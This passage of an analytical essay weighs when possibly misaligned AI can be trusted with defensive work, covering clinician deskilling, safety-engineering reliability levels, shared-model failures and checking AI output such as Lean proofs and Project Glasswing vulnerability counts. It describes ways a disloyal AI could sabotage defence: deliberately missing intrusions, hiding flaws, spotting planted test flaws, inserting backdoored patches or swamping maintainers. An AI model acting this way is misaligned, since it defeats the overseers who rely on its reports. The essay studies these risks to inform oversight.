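A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The association with AI remained after adjustment for age and sex. Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, objects that the study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which could greatly affect how many adenomas they find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, found per examination hardly changed.

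Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in a prospective trial in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using the software. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the final figure was no better or worse than the first. Among the six experienced doctors, the share went from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%.

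The trial's estimate for experienced doctors, though imprecise, is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the one in Poland, where all the doctors were experienced. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so this isn't a disagreement between opposing groups of researchers. One possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors had little reason to rely on the software because it did not help them. The studies also used different products and measured different things.

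Other evidence is thin. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with the software did better in later examinations, but they studied only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. Even so, Scientific American cites a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

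Zhou describes research in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across colonoscopy videos when detection software was running. If they were searching less of the picture themselves, that is complacency. The other studies could not measure how much harm this complacency does when software fails silently, because the Polish and Norwegian doctors knew when the software was off. A doctor who wrongly believes it is working has no reason to look harder, so a silent failure could do more harm than an absence the doctor knows about.

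As a rough estimate, if the software adds 8 percentage points to the detection rate when it works, as in the pooled trials, and doctors who have grown used to it do 6 points worse without it, as in Poland, clinics would detect more overall unless it failed in more than 8/14 of examinations, or 57%. The two figures come from different populations, and Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that earlier exposure to AI had lowered the unassisted rates in some trials, which would make the software look better than it is. Still, even the pessimistic Polish study suggests a much milder reliance than the firm's. The estimate would not apply to a clinic that dismissed its experienced doctors because the software was good.

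### Failures that look like quiet days

Staff who investigate a false alarm soon find out that it was false, but a missed attack raises no alarm to investigate. If the firm with reduced staff had an AI that detected nothing, it would still have a 70% chance of getting through a year without a breach, and a 34% chance of getting through three. With an AI that misses only one serious attack in ten, the chance of three years without a breach is 91%. So three such years raise the odds that the AI works, rather than detects nothing, by a factor of less than three. The evidence is weaker still if the firm depends on the same AI to report breaches.

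A defensive AI could also fail deliberately. To help an intruder, it would only need to ignore one login among millions. If someone found the login afterwards, the miss would look like the ordinary errors that every detector makes. Overseers who would catch an AI at once if it attacked a network might therefore never catch it deliberately failing to defend one. Carlsmith lists "differential sabotage", the possibility that AIs might deliberately do worse at safety work than at other work, among the more fundamental worries about using AI for safety. Cotra's argument about biodefence describes a motive for such sabotage.

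Attackers outside the firm make matters worse because they choose which weakness to use and when. A forum essay, *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, calls this the "many-to-one" problem, because defenders have to secure many weak points while an attacker needs only one success. Suppose there are 20 ways into a network and the AI has a 2% chance of being blind to each. Against attackers who pick a way in at random, it misses 2% of attacks. Against an attacker who can try them all unnoticed, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%. The AI's skill is the same in both cases, but 33% is the firm's break-even point. An attacker can find out which methods the AI misses by buying the same product and testing them against it in private.

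### How engineers rate protective devices

Safety engineers have long dealt with equipment whose failure has no effect until the equipment is needed. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, give the example of a storage tank. One system controls the filling, and a separate safety system, with its own level sensor and valve, stops the tank overflowing if the first system fails. A failure in the safety system has no effect while the controls work, but engineers still require it to be reliable because the plant runs on the assumption that it will work.

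IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, rates a protective function by how much risk reduction the plant relies on it to provide. The levels for functions needed only occasionally appear in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a training document from an industry group:

| Safety integrity level | Average chance of failing when needed | Risk reduction relied on |
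|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

Designers of protective devices estimate the risk without the device, decide how much risk they can tolerate, and require the device to make up the difference. Suppose a firm will tolerate a 1% yearly chance of a breach. If the chance without the AI is 10%, the AI may miss 10% of serious attacks. If the firm then cuts staff and the chance without the AI rises to 30%, the AI may miss only 3.3%. The AI's work is equally defensive in both cases, but its allowed miss rate falls by two-thirds because the firm has removed other protections. Under this method, the reliability required of a device depends on how much people rely on it. The bounded-downside argument starts instead from the fact that the device only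 protects, so it doesn't account for that reliance.

The standard also comes with a way of calculating the chance of failure. Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected faults, meaning faults that disable the device without anyone noticing, and let T be the time between full tests. Shortly after a test, the device is almost certainly working. At time t after the test, the chance that it has already failed is about λt, which climbs steadily from zero to λT. Its average over the interval is

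λT/2

With one such fault per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), this comes to 0.000001 × 8,760/2, or about 0.0044. That puts the device in level 2 and means it cuts risk by a factor of roughly 228. Monthly testing lowers the figure to about 0.0004, which moves the device up to level 3.

The formula was built for random hardware faults and assumes that they are independent of when the plant needs the device. Lundteigen and Rausand note that the result is also the average share of time the device is down, which here is about 38 hours a year. An accident at a random moment has a 0.44% chance of happening while the device is down, but an attacker who knows when it is down will succeed every time. Among 1,000 such devices, about four are down at any given moment, and an attacker who can tell which ones needs to attack only those.

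A disloyal AI also breaks the assumption that a full test finds every fault and that repair makes the device as good as new. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, shows the effect of incomplete tests on a shutdown valve that has 0.016 dangerous faults a year and gets a full test every four years. With only the full test, the valve's average chance of failing when needed is 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months, which can find only some kinds of fault, cuts that to 0.015. Even an hourly partial test could not cut it below 0.014, because the faults it misses could go undetected for up to four years, until the next full test.

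An AI's untested behaviour includes what it does when it is sure that an intruder is real and that nobody is testing it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it would let a particular kind of intruder through, and that no available test would show this. Testing every day instead of every year would leave the 5% unchanged. A full test eventually brings this figure down for the valve, but there is no equivalent for the AI unless its developers can recognise disloyalty or remove it.

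The simple formula also applies only where real demands are rare, no more than about one a year. HSE explains that tests are meant to find dangerous faults before a real demand exposes them, so tests should be considerably more frequent than demands. In a network that strangers probe every day, demands come more often than tests, and attackers will usually find a new blind spot before the next scheduled test. The engineers' principle of requiring more of a defender the more people rely on it therefore applies to AI, but the 0.0044 figure can't be carried over with it.

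### Many firms, one defender

Suppose 1,000 firms have all cut their staff, and each would face a 30% chance of a breach a year without its AI. The AI misses a tenth of serious attacks, on average. The expected number of breaches is 30 a year, down from 100 before any of them had AI. If the firms use unrelated defenders, whose misses are independent, the count will be between about 20 and 40 nearly every year.

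If the firms share one model, their defences can all fail at once. Suppose the model stops every serious attack in nine years out of ten, and in the tenth a blind spot makes it miss all of them. The expected number of breaches is still 30 a year, but they all come in the tenth year, which has about 300, three times as many as a normal year before AI.

Firms have reason to prefer 30 breaches a year for ten years to 300 in one year, because the 300 would probably cost more in total. Specialists who rebuild networks can only be in one place at a time, and hospitals that normally take each other's patients can't do so if all of them are down. The calculation assumes that attackers don't respond. A blind spot shared by 1,000 firms is worth far more to an attacker than one that gives access to a single firm, so more attackers will look for it, and the chance of a breach in the bad year could go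 well above 30%.

Sharing also has advantages, because the vendor can fix a known flaw for everyone at once and spend more on testing than any single firm could. This may well lower the average miss rate, but the remaining misses would still cluster. A single firm has little reason to consider the clustering, because its own chance of a breach is 3% whatever the others choose.

Using several defenders helps less if one cause can disable more than one of them, which engineers call common-cause failure. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the effect for a system of three devices that works as long as any two of them do, with the same fault rate and yearly test as above. If faults were fully independent, the chance of the system failing when needed would be about 0.00008, against 0.0044 for one device. If one fault in ten strikes all three devices together, the chance is about 0.0005, and shared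 faults account for some 87% of it. Three copies of one AI model would presumably share far more than a tenth of their faults, since any blind spot or disloyal goal from training would be in all of them. If they shared every fault, three copies would protect no better than one.

AIs may also check less when other AIs are working with them. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found the pattern its title describes across 12 business and software tasks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause. In one task, the AI had to build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Missing a case was fatal, but no program could catch every case and stay within the budget. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of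 nine copies of the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. They ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

With most models, the teams' programs caught far fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The share caught was 59 percentage points lower with Mythos Preview, 36 lower with Opus 4.7 and 35 lower with Opus 4.6, but only 5 lower with Opus 4.1 and 1 lower with Sonnet 4.6. Judging by the logs of Mythos Preview's runs, this seems to have happened because the teams were less likely to try the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it would let patients die. They were also less likely to fix the problem when an agent did discover it. Across all the models, the single agent was ahead by 24 points on average, and the gap shrank to 4 once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found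 the harm and tried to fix it.

Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in bystanders who each leave an emergency to somebody else. The whole program could fail even if every coder on the team finished its own module correctly.

Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety document for everyone. A plan that relies on several layers of AI checking may therefore get less checking than one agent would do if it knew it was responsible for the whole result.

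The experiment is only indirect evidence about guards, because its agents were building software and faced no attacker. All the agents were Claude models, and another Claude model labelled the behaviour in the logs. In a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap instead of the largest, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference. A model that does well as a single agent can therefore do much worse in a team, and its result in one task doesn't predict the gap in another.

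### Keeping the old protections

A supporter of the argument can accept all this and reply that people should keep their existing defences. If the firm keeps its staff, its undefended risk stays at 10%, and an AI that only raises alarms cannot leave the firm worse off, however badly the AI fails. This is correct, but the firm then forgoes the $500,000 saving in salaries, which may have been most of its reason for buying the AI. It could compromise by cutting fewer people. If its undefended risk rose only to 20%, the AI could miss up to half of serious attacks without raising the firm's risk above the original 10%.

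Staff who stay may still lose their skills, so the firm would also need to rehearse without the AI. Suppose it turns the AI off for one month in twelve, and this keeps the staff skilled enough to hold the yearly chance of a breach without the AI at 10%. If the AI misses a tenth of serious attacks, the overall yearly chance of a breach is 1.75%, and nearly half of that comes from the month without the AI. If the firm never rehearsed and its risk without the AI rose to 30%, the yearly chance with the AI running would be 3%. On these figures, rehearsal lowers the chance of a breach even if the AI catches the other nine-tenths of attacks as expected, and if the AI catches nothing, the firm faces a 10% risk instead of 30%.

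It is less clear that rehearsal preserves skill. The Polish centres switched their software on and off by date, so their doctors regularly worked without it, but their unassisted detection rate still fell. If the software caused that fall, regular practice was not enough to prevent it. The Norwegian results are more reassuring, since the doctors kept their detection rate after the software was removed. Neither study followed doctors long enough to show what happens to people who have worked with AI for a decade, or who never learned the job without it.

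Backup staff also look like a waste of money in a quiet year. Most years are quiet even with a useless AI, so a firm would be tempted to cut the staff whether or not the AI worked. Competitors that have already cut theirs can charge less. Regulators or insurers could require firms to keep a fallback, as they might where customers bear the losses, but then every firm would forgo the savings from cutting staff.

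In some defensive work, the old protections will fail whatever people do. When AI can build an exploit within an hour of a patch, a human team that once had a month to respond cannot keep the firm's risk at 10%. The best substitute for one AI may then be another, ideally from a different developer so that they share fewer faults. People can also limit the damage a breach does. A hospital that can disconnect its network and run on paper for several days has a fallback that does not depend on any AI. It also has to practise this, and each practice day slows care for real patients.

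## The argument that defensive work can be checked

The other main reason for trusting a doubtful AI with defensive work is that people can catch its failures before they do harm. If someone tests every patch an AI writes, the AI's motives seem to matter little, because a bad patch goes in the bin whether the cause was malice or a slip. The argument has four premises:

1. People can judge the output without trusting whoever produced it.
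2. Checking the output costs less than producing it.
3. The check covers everything about the output that matters.
4. Nothing takes effect before the check.

A firm can safely depend on a patch that it has checked thoroughly, so reliance does not undermine this argument. The more bad outputs the check catches, the more leniency the argument supports.

### What a check is worth

Let c be the share of bad outputs that the check catches. Only the rest, 1 − c, go on to do harm, so the job is worth giving if

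p × (1 − c) × H < B

The tolerable failure rate was B/H, and it is now 1/(1 − c) times as high. A check that catches 90% of bad outputs raises it tenfold, and one that catches 99% raises it a hundredfold. For the job with a benefit of 10 and a harm of 10,000, a 90% check raises the limit from 0.1% to 1%, and the number of clean trials needed falls from 2,995 to 299. (The limit cannot exceed 100%, and it rises slightly less if a rejected output also wipes out the benefit.)

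Checking uses up some of the benefit. If it uses up 4 of the 10 units, a check that catches 90% of bad outputs raises the limit sixfold instead of tenfold. A check that catches half of the bad outputs and uses up half of the benefit does not raise the limit.

The value of c also depends on why the outputs are bad. Suppose a set of tests catches 99% of honest mistakes but only half of deliberate sabotage. With these tests, developers could tolerate a hundred times as many honest mistakes from the AI, but only twice as much sabotage. Developers can measure c on many honest mistakes but very few known cases of sabotage, so their estimate is likely to be too high for a disloyal AI.

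The formula also leaves out what overseers learn about the AI when a check catches a bad output. Suppose an AI sabotages every output, and a check has a 90% chance of catching each one. If overseers withdraw the AI after the first catch, it gets about 0.11 bad outputs through on average. If they instead treat each catch as an ordinary bug and ask for another version, the AI has a 65% chance of getting at least one through in ten attempts.

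### Proofs and specifications

A formal proof comes closest to satisfying all four premises. The mathematician Thomas Hales describes it in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) as a proof that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) pointed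 out that nobody had yet understood the proof.

The communities first checked the statement being proved. Their library already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted, so Alpöge could not have worded it to suit the proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the new code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same raw proof file. Several checking programs, written by different people in different languages, then accepted the file. The checks ran on an inert copy because Lean source code can run commands on the machine that compiles it, and malicious code could have taken effect before the check ended.

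In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) recorded that one independent checker took only about 28 minutes on a large computer and another just over three minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with Anthropic's own coding agent, but others don't have to take the results on trust, because the files and commands are public and anyone whose computer has enough memory can repeat the checks.

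In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman objects that believing a result because Lean has accepted it is "basically an appeal to authority". That is true, but the authority is a checking program, not the AI that wrote the proof. Someone who doubts the AI would want to rely on the checker instead, provided the checker is sound.

People were still asking in 2026 whether the checkers were sound. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike in bugs found in Lean's core checker and other checkers after AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI asked for a proof might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not yet seen an AI do this without being asked, but responded by writing con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can never accept a false proof. Con-leche was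 one of the programs that accepted Alpöge's proof.

A proof also has to prove the right thing. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, explains what people should test before they trust such AI-written code. In a passage quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), Buzzard estimates that in around 38 of 290 cases the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper addresses a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI had never said the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who knew only that it compiled could easily have assumed so.

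Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found a similar gap in OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. They report that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof. The formal theorem can be correct (Hales lists a Navier–Stokes result among the theorems with formal proofs) and still not support the written argument. They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer could solve in general. People will therefore have to read the formal statement themselves, at least when the result matters.

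Verified software comes with the same kind of proof, so people need to read only the specification. For the Riemann hypothesis, that meant reading one short definition instead of 17 million lines. But mathematicians had agreed on what the hypothesis says long before any AI tried to prove it, whereas someone usually has to write a software specification from scratch.

It is easy to write a specification that leaves something out. A program that sorts names meets the specification "The output is in alphabetical order", but so does a program that deletes every name. The specification must add that the output contains the same names as the input. Similarly, Breitner's checker is guaranteed never to accept a false proof, but a program that rejected every proof would also meet that guarantee. The versions of the verified checkers that came with Lean at the time in fact declined to process Alpöge's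 proof, because they didn't support one of its constructions. The newest version of con-leche did support it.

A verified encryption program could still leak its key through its running time if the specification omits timing. An untrusted AI can safely write the code and the proof, but the proof offers little protection against sabotage if the AI also writes the specification and nobody reads the specification carefully.

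### Flaws and patches

An AI that reports a flaw in a program can attach an input that triggers the flaw. An engineer can then check the report by running that input on a spare copy of the program, without having to trust the AI. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which maintains widely used encryption software, saying that a report with a real exploit is "basically job done for an engineer".

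Reproducing a flaw shows that it exists but not that it matters. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) cites an evaluation in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high severity, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. It also reports that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, received five "confirmed" flaws from Mythos Preview. After hours of checking, one remained, and it was low severity. An AI that wanted to exhaust a project's volunteers could send them hundreds of real but trivial flaws, all of which would pass a reproducibility test.

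Patches are harder to check, because a patch has to stop the attack without breaking anything else. Tests run the patched program on a fixed list of inputs, so they can miss problems on other inputs. Release notes reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE describe a security fix that made the file-copying tool rsync reject legitimate links between folders. A later version corrected the error.

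That was an honest mistake, and sabotage could be much harder to find. Suppose a patch works correctly unless the input contains one particular 64-bit number, which lets the sender in. A tester trying a million numbers a second would need about 585,000 years to try them all. Someone reading the patch might notice the odd check for that number in a minute, so c depends heavily on whether anyone reads the code.

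In *Claude Security*, Anthropic promises users of its patching tool that "Nothing ships without your approval." This satisfies the premise that nothing takes effect before the check, but approval adds little if the person giving it looks only at whether the tests passed. Reviewers will be more tempted to do that as the number of patches grows. In the tool's first three weeks, its users patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7. Many organisations with access to Mythos Preview also use it to write patches, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

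### Estimating what nobody reported

An AI's report that it found nothing is the hardest output to check. An honest AI that searched sound code and a disloyal AI that searched code full of vulnerabilities would produce the same short message. To check it, someone has to search again, which takes about as much work as the original search, and if the second search also finds nothing, the same doubt applies to it.

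Capture–recapture, a method that ecologists use to count wild animals, can estimate how much a search missed. Suppose two reviewers search the same program separately. One finds 60 flaws, the other finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 40 of the first reviewer's 60 flaws, or two-thirds. If the second reviewer finds two-thirds of all flaws, then the 50 are two-thirds of the total, which is

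60 × 50 / 40 = 75

Between them the reviewers found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70, so they probably both missed about 5.

The calculation assumes that all flaws are about equally easy to find and that the reviewers are independent, meaning that the second reviewer is no better at spotting the flaws the first one found than at spotting the rest. Two copies of one model violate the independence assumption. Suppose the program really has 150 flaws and the model can recognise only 75 of them. Two copies could again find 60 and 50 flaws, with 40 in common, which would again give an estimate of 75 in total. The estimate would imply that they had missed 5 flaws, when they had actually missed 80.

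The estimated number of missed flaws falls as the copies become more alike. If both find the same 50 flaws, the formula gives a total of 50, which suggests that they missed none. Disloyalty has the same effect as a shared blind spot, since copies that want to keep the same ten flaws secret will leave them off both lists.

Mozilla's tests of its Firefox browser suggest how many flaws a model can miss. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update on the restricted release of Mythos Preview, reports that Mozilla found 271 flaws in Firefox 150 with that model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The two versions differ, but probably not enough to explain a tenfold gap. If two copies of Opus 4.6 had found nearly the same flaws in Firefox 148, the formula would have implied that few remained.

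Reviewers who differ more give a better estimate of the total number of flaws, but models from two developers may still share much of their training text. A human reviewer is more independent but may find too few flaws for a reliable estimate. If an AI finds 60 flaws and a person finds 5, 4 of which the AI also found, the estimate is 75. It would be 100 if the AI had found 3 of the person's 5, and 60 if it had found all 5.

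Overseers can also plant flaws and see how many the AI reports. Suppose they plant 20, and the AI finds 18 of them along with 45 real ones. If it also finds 90% of the real flaws, there are about 50, and it has missed about 5. But if the AI can recognise the planted flaws, it can report all 20 and leave out any real ones it chooses, and the overseers will estimate that it missed none. This is a real possibility, because models easily recognised UK AISI's test scenarios when asked. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, in which case overseers would overestimate the share of real flaws that even an honest AI finds.

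A stronger test would use real flaws that people or another developer's model had found but not yet published, so the AI would have nothing artificial to notice. But the test would still measure only how well the AI finds the sorts of flaws those reviewers find.

In some cases the AI can prove that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw, rather than only report that it found none. For example, if it proves that a program never writes outside the memory set aside for it, a checker can confirm this. Such a proof usually takes far more work than a scan and covers only the kinds of flaw named in the specification.

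### Project Glasswing's results

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 with about 50 partners, has tested the premise about cost on a large scale. By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Outsiders can follow more of Anthropic's own scans of open-source projects, because that code is public. Coopersmith (2026) noted some of the May counts in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November counts on its public dashboard.

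| Flaws in open-source projects, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

By May, reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had examined 1,752 reported flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real and agreed with the high or critical rating for 62.4%. By November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 reported flaws of all severities and confirmed 94.2%.

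But few of the flaws had fixes. Anthropic said in May that progress on software security used to depend on how fast people could find flaws, but was now "limited by how quickly we can verify, disclose, and patch" them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. In November the company still described human review as "the rate limiting step".

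The premise that checking takes less work than doing is true of a single flaw that a human expert would otherwise have had to find. When an AI can produce thousands of candidates, checking them takes more work than finding them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gave totals of over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews on 8 October. By 2 November, the number of candidates had risen by almost 9,000 and the number of reviews by only a few hundred.

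People are tempted to skip checking when it falls behind. The outside firms had reviewed about 17% of the candidates by November. If people acted on every finding while checking only that share, a check that caught 90% of bad findings would catch about 15% overall, and the tolerable failure rate would rise by a factor of about 1.2 instead of ten. Project Glasswing has avoided acting on unchecked findings so far, because unreviewed findings wait in a queue or go to maintainers who can check them. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside firm's review.

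The new service, OSS Scanner, also sends its reports straight to the projects that ask for them. Pogorelec writes that professional testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version and judged only one invalid, though another 11 were duplicates. By contrast, the security company VulnCheck counted 34 published reports for curl, of which the maintainers had rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. Part of the difference may be that the firms count a flaw as real even if the maintainers consider it harmless in practice, so even the share of correct reports depends on who checks them.

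The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that hardly any of the flaws had been fixed. Schneier thought there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. Anthropic had already given some reasons for the low count: most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw before it becomes public, some patches appear without an announcement, and maintainers were overloaded. It also had a reason for secrecy, since details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers.

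Anthropic partly answers the complaint with a public ledger. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, the ledger holds a hash, a short code calculated from the full description. When Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the company has not changed the text. This prevents Anthropic from inventing flaws after the fact, but it does not let outsiders judge the unpublished ones. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners discover in their own software. BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*, summarising a Reuters story, puts the programme's total at over 100,000 flaws from April to July. For most of those, outsiders must still rely on the companies' own claims.

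The fullest outside accounting so far, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), is critical. It credits Anthropic with 442 publicly catalogued flaws, about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers are known to have used two of them. VulnCheck counts 217 fixes and Anthropic counts 629. KIberblick explains that the lower figure covers only ledger entries marked as fixed, while the higher one includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. KIberblick adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its article with an advertisement. Even by Anthropic's count, seven in eight reported flaws had no known patch.

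The ledger marks 1,654 of its 7,349 entries, more than a fifth, as duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings. On that definition, these entries repeat flaws that Claude models had already found. VulnCheck also suggests that other people found these flaws first while Anthropic's reports waited, but the definition does not support that reading. The duplicates fit the worry that copies of one model overlap in what they find, but we can't measure the overlap from them because Anthropic does not say how often its models scanned the same code.

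None of these counts measures what the models missed. A 94.2% confirmation rate means about six in a hundred reviewed reports were wrong. A model could reach 100% while deliberately leaving flaws out of its reports. Later OSS Scanner scans look for flaws that earlier ones overlooked, but the same developer's models run both.

### Checkable attacks

None of the four premises mentions defence. An exploit is as easy to check as a reported flaw, and an AI that cracks an encryption key produces a number that anyone can test. If checking justifies weaker alignment, it does so for these offensive jobs too.

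In one respect, an attacker's work is easier to check than a defender's. One working attack proves that there is a way into a system, but without a formal proof, no number of failed attacks can prove that there is no way in, which is what a defender most needs to know.

Checking defensive work can require offensive work. The most convincing evidence for a reported flaw is a working exploit, so overseers who insist on that evidence are asking their defensive AI to write attack code. They can instead ask for an input that only crashes the program, which shows that something is wrong but often not whether an attacker could use it.

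Defenders have one real advantage because they can often work in public. Dozens of people could repeat the checks on Alpöge's proof within a day because nobody had a reason to hide it. A group developing an exploit will usually want to keep it secret, so fewer people can check it. Work on air filters and verified public software benefits fully from openness. Openness helps less with unpatched flaws, as Project Glasswing's secrecy shows, and with patches that attackers can study before users install them.

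Some defensive jobs leave no time for a check. An AI that cuts off intruders within seconds acts before anyone can review its decision, so an overseer who finds a mistake can only repair the damage. An AI that writes exploits for a government can usually wait days while people test them. If checkability were the only consideration, the AI writing exploits would need weaker evidence of alignment than the one cutting off intruders.

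A single job can also mix checkable and uncheckable work. When an AI scans a hospital's software and reports 12 flaws, engineers can reproduce each one and hardly need to trust the AI. If the hospital then assumes that the rest of its software is sound, it is trusting the AI to have found and reported every flaw.

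## Whether a defender must be able to attack

An AI that can find every flaw in a hospital's software can also find one that an intruder could use. The danger this poses depends partly on how much of an attacker's skill defensive work requires. If a good defender must be able to do everything an attacker can, a disloyal defender could cause as much harm as a disloyal attacker with the same access, so the harm H would be no smaller for defensive work than for offence-capable work.

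### The symmetry thesis

The forum post *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* responds to people who think humanity can simply decline to build dangerous AI. It concerns existential threats, which could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. It argues that to protect people from these threats indefinitely, without itself damaging humanity's future, aligned AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the misaligned AIs it defends against, so weak AI could not defend people against strong AI. Given the same resources as the attacker, the defender must be able to do all the damage the attacker could do. It may need some abilities to a greater or lesser degree than the attacker, and others that the attacker lacks.

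The author calls the idea old, admits not having argued for it well, and suspects it is too strong as stated. Three reasons support it. One is that attackers and defenders need the same understanding of their field. A hacker and a security engineer both have to know about programming, operating systems and networks, and how weaknesses arise in them. A malware writer who changes sides can contribute to security, and a security professional could write malware.

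Both sides also have to search for weaknesses. A defender can sometimes wait for attackers to reveal a weakness and then fix it, but not when a single failure would do too much damage.

Finally, a lopsided conflict can include smaller fights in which both sides need similar skills. An occupying army and the guerrillas who resist it have very different resources, but when a few soldiers from each side meet, both groups need marksmanship, tactics and coordination. The same is true of police officers in a gunfight with terrorists. The police also need skills that terrorists don't, such as tracking suspects, and the author sees fewer skills that only terrorists need.

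The author also raises the objection that an attacker has to show only that one weakness exists, while a defender has to make sure that none does. A defender can sometimes rule out a whole class of weaknesses with a general measure, without searching for them one by one. Formal verification does this for software, and it requires very different abilities from hacking.

The objection is right about individual measures, but an attacker can still use any kind of weakness that remains. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, 70 of which come from mishandling memory, and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each flaw the defender leaves.

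| What the defender does | Flaws left | Chance the attacker finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | over 99.9% |
| Rules out memory flaws, without searching | 30 | 96% |
| Searches for every kind of flaw and finds 90% | 10 | 65% |
| Rules out memory flaws, then finds 90% of the rest | 3 | 27% |

If 70 of a program's 100 flaws are memory flaws, ruling out memory flaws barely helps on its own, because an attacker needs only one of the other 30. It helps a lot when somebody also searches for those 30. So a complete defence probably needs most of the attacker's skill at finding weaknesses, at least until defenders can rule out nearly every class of flaw.

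The thesis is about a complete defence, one that holds indefinitely against the worst threats. But people decide how far to trust an AI one job at a time, and they can divide a defence among many systems. One system might verify code, another look for flaws and a third watch the network. Together they could have every ability on the author's list, even if no single system had them all.

### Knowing, being able and being disposed

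The thesis conflates three things that matter differently for trust. An AI may know how attacks work, for example that some programs will run a stranger's code if they receive the wrong input. It may be able to attack, by turning that knowledge into an exploit that works on a real machine with its protections switched on. And it may be disposed to attack, so that it would do so given the chance and a reason.

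In the formula for the tolerable failure rate, the disposition to attack is part of p, the chance of misbehaviour, and the ability to attack is part of H, along with the AI's access. Knowledge alone adds little to either, though it is usually a step towards ability.

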